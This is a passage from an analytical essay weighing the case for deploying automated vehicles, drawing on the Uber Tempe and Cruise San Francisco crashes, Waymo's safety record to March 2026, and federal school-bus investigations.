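In RAND's comparison, regulators choose when to allow automated vehicles. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that the industry's talk of saving lives distracts from other ways to save them. They recommend the Safe System approach, in which planners accept that drivers make mistakes and redesign roads so that fewer of those mistakes are fatal. For example, roundabouts slow traffic and prevent collisions at the most dangerous angles, and barriers keep cars from crossing into oncoming traffic. They report that road deaths in Minnesota, one of the first American states to adopt the approach, fell by 40 per cent in ten years.

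They also criticise companies for implying that automated vehicles could prevent all of the world's 1.25 million annual road deaths. Many of those deaths occur in countries where automated vehicles would work poorly because the roads have few markings, while roundabouts would still work because they don't need software.

Kalra and Groves partly answer this by varying their assumptions about how safe ordinary cars would become. Governments can also build roundabouts while licensing automated vehicles. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018), a RAND report, combines both approaches in describing how the United States could end road deaths by 2050. Minnesota's figure probably overstates the effect of redesigning roads, since road deaths nationwide fell by about a quarter between 2005 and 2011.

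But the alternatives still reduce the benefit of automated cars. If safer roads would cut deaths by 40 per cent anyway, cars that prevent nine deaths in ten would prevent only 60 per cent as many as they would on today's roads. This weakens the case for a dangerous early car much more than the case for a safe one. A smaller benefit is still a gain if the car causes no extra harm, but it may not make up for 20,000 deaths in the first decade.

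### Tempe and San Francisco

On 18 March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Koopman and Widen summarise the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The software failed to track her properly and didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer had fitted. The safety driver, whose job was to take over when the computer failed, wasn't watching the road. The NTSB also found profound faults in Uber's safety culture. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and faced no criminal charge, while the driver received probation.

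Koopman and Widen point out that this death came far earlier than expected from the death rate for human drivers. If Uber's cars had driven three million miles by then, a rate of one death per 74 million miles would have meant about a 4 per cent chance of a death. One death is weak statistical evidence, but the investigators' findings about the software and the brakes don't depend on statistics.

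Part of the danger was foreseeable. Ten months earlier, Sparrow and Howard had warned that people stop watching a system that nearly always works, and may then need from two to more than thirty seconds to understand what is happening. They thought trained engineers could partly resist this tendency, which is a reason to supervise safety drivers closely.

Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's driverless cars, defends road testing in the comments on *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019). He says that a test with a safety driver and basic care exposes the public to slightly less risk than ordinary driving, which people do for much less important reasons, such as delivering pizza. If he is right, companies can learn on public roads without putting people at extra risk for a future benefit. Uber's testing shows how much this defence depends on the safety driver and the brakes. Uber sold its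 automated-driving division in 2020 without having produced a driverless taxi.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got further and was carrying passengers without a safety driver. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe its cars were. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars from every American city, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

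Pulling over is supposed to be a safety manoeuvre. Koopman and Widen argue that companies must consider what harm a car could do after its first reaction to a crash. They left the Cruise case aside because investigators were still establishing the facts. Kalra's fear of a backlash proved partly right. The crash and the company's response to it ended Cruise's service, but they didn't stop the industry.

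### Waymo's record to March 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept expanding. By the end of March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's data page, about 81 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 67 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 52 million in Los Angeles, 16 million in Austin and 5 million in Atlanta.

Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counts every crash regardless of fault. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag opened and 82 per cent fewer that caused any reported injury. The 94 per cent reduction is 47 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. A count as small as 3 could vary a lot by chance, so the 95 per cent confidence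 interval is roughly 82 to 99 per cent fewer, assuming the figure of 50 is exact.

Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but there are some outside checks. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's safety research, which includes work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re, has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. It also reports that analysts see a limitation in the cars driving only on city roads that Waymo has mapped. The results are therefore little evidence of how safe the cars would be on a country road in snow.

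The comparison with human drivers could still be somewhat unfair, because Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. But the human figure would have to be more than five times too high to explain away even the lower end of that interval. An error that large is much less likely when the human drivers are from the same cities than when the comparison uses the national average, so the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on these streets is strong.

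Pedestrians as a group have shared in the overall gain. Quartz reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. This resolves Goodall's worry for pedestrians in general, but not for every smaller group, and federal investigators are now looking at one such group.

Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs out. Waymo updated the software in its whole fleet by November 2025. But on 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying most of the incidents happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School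 Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The NTSB is also investigating, and Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes its preliminary findings about an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

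Eleven days later, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind another vehicle. The car was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braking, and the child reported minor injuries. The crash happened within two blocks of a primary school as children were arriving, with a crossing guard on duty. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for such a place. A slower car might not have hit her, but a human driver might have been going faster, so the crash and her minor injuries are not enough to tell whether the computer drove well.

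Waymo's school bus incidents resemble Koopman and Widen's imagined case, though without the deaths. Waymo's overall injury rate could stay very low while children at bus stops faced a higher risk than before. Nobody can tell from the published incidents whether their risk has risen, since that requires knowing how often human drivers pass the same buses. A state government could protect the children without banning Waymo's cars, by keeping them off streets near schools when buses are running until Waymo shows that it has fixed the fault.

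### What the mileage shows about deaths

In early 2024, when the robotaxi companies each claimed to have driven one to three million miles, Koopman and Widen wrote that it might take a hundred times as many to learn much about deaths. Waymo has now driven about that many, and it is still unclear whether its vehicles reduce road deaths.

At one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 220 million miles. Cars exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without a death, so even if nobody had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars, that could have been chance. But people have died in such crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and killed a man in one of the others.

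With so few deaths, one more or one fewer would change the result substantially. If there had been two deaths where the human average predicts three, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 92 per cent below the human rate to 140 per cent above it. The human average is also an uncertain benchmark, because it includes fast rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive. If the streets where Waymo drives are half as deadly as average, human drivers would be expected to cause only one or two deaths over the same distance.

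The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, since many crashes that seriously injure people could also kill them. But Koopman and Widen question how accurately anyone can use less serious crashes to predict deaths. Waymo's cars also share software, so one bad update could cause many severe crashes at once. We can learn little about that risk from a record of separate accidents.

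### Was the 2017 argument right?

The argument for allowing an automated car depends on how safe the car is now. If a company could show that its car was already 10 per cent safer than human drivers, the argument would be strong even before anyone knew whether the car would improve. It would hardly depend on a distant benefit, because deaths would fall from the first year. If the car never improved, allowing it would still have saved some lives. The government would only need to check that no group ran a greater risk, and that the 10 per cent wasn't due to better brakes or easier roads.

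The argument for deploying cars that were not yet safer than human drivers was weak. All the benefit depended on learning, and nobody had a well-founded estimate of how much faster the cars would improve through mass use than through testing. Companies could also learn from simulators, test tracks and careful supervised driving, so they couldn't claim that the benefit required exposing the public to extra danger. The people on the road had not agreed to the risk, and some would die before any later improvement could help them.

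RAND's scenario didn't happen. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, and no company had shown that its cars were 10 per cent safer on ordinary roads, so regulators never faced the choice that Kalra and Groves described. But the gain they thought possible from automated driving now looks realistic, at least for injuries on city streets.

Waymo's experience gives less support to the assumption about learning. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, roughly 15,000 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by March 2026. Waymo therefore achieved a large improvement without widespread use, which is part of what Kalra and Groves thought implausible. The improvement wasn't rapid, since Google started the project in 2009, and driving on public roads probably helped a great deal. Templeton says Google learned an immense amount from it. But learning from a few thousand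 supervised or closely monitored cars is very different from selling immature cars to millions of people. Mass sales might have produced the same improvement sooner or caused more crashes like the one in Tempe.

The argument against waiting for perfection is stronger now than it was in 2017, because Waymo's cars now have a safety record. If Waymo's advantage holds up in a new city with similar streets, every year of delay there will leave people with avoidable injuries. That supports letting Waymo expand gradually, with someone outside the company checking the results in each city, but it doesn't support letting companies without such a record do the same. Uber and Cruise could make the same promise about future lives as Waymo, so the promise alone was no reason to prefer a careful company to a careless one.

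Waymo's success doesn't justify Uber's tests in hindsight either. Anyone who defends Herzberg's death by pointing to the lives that automated vehicles may save would have to show that saving those lives depended on testing a car with its emergency braking disabled, and nothing in Waymo's record suggests that it did.
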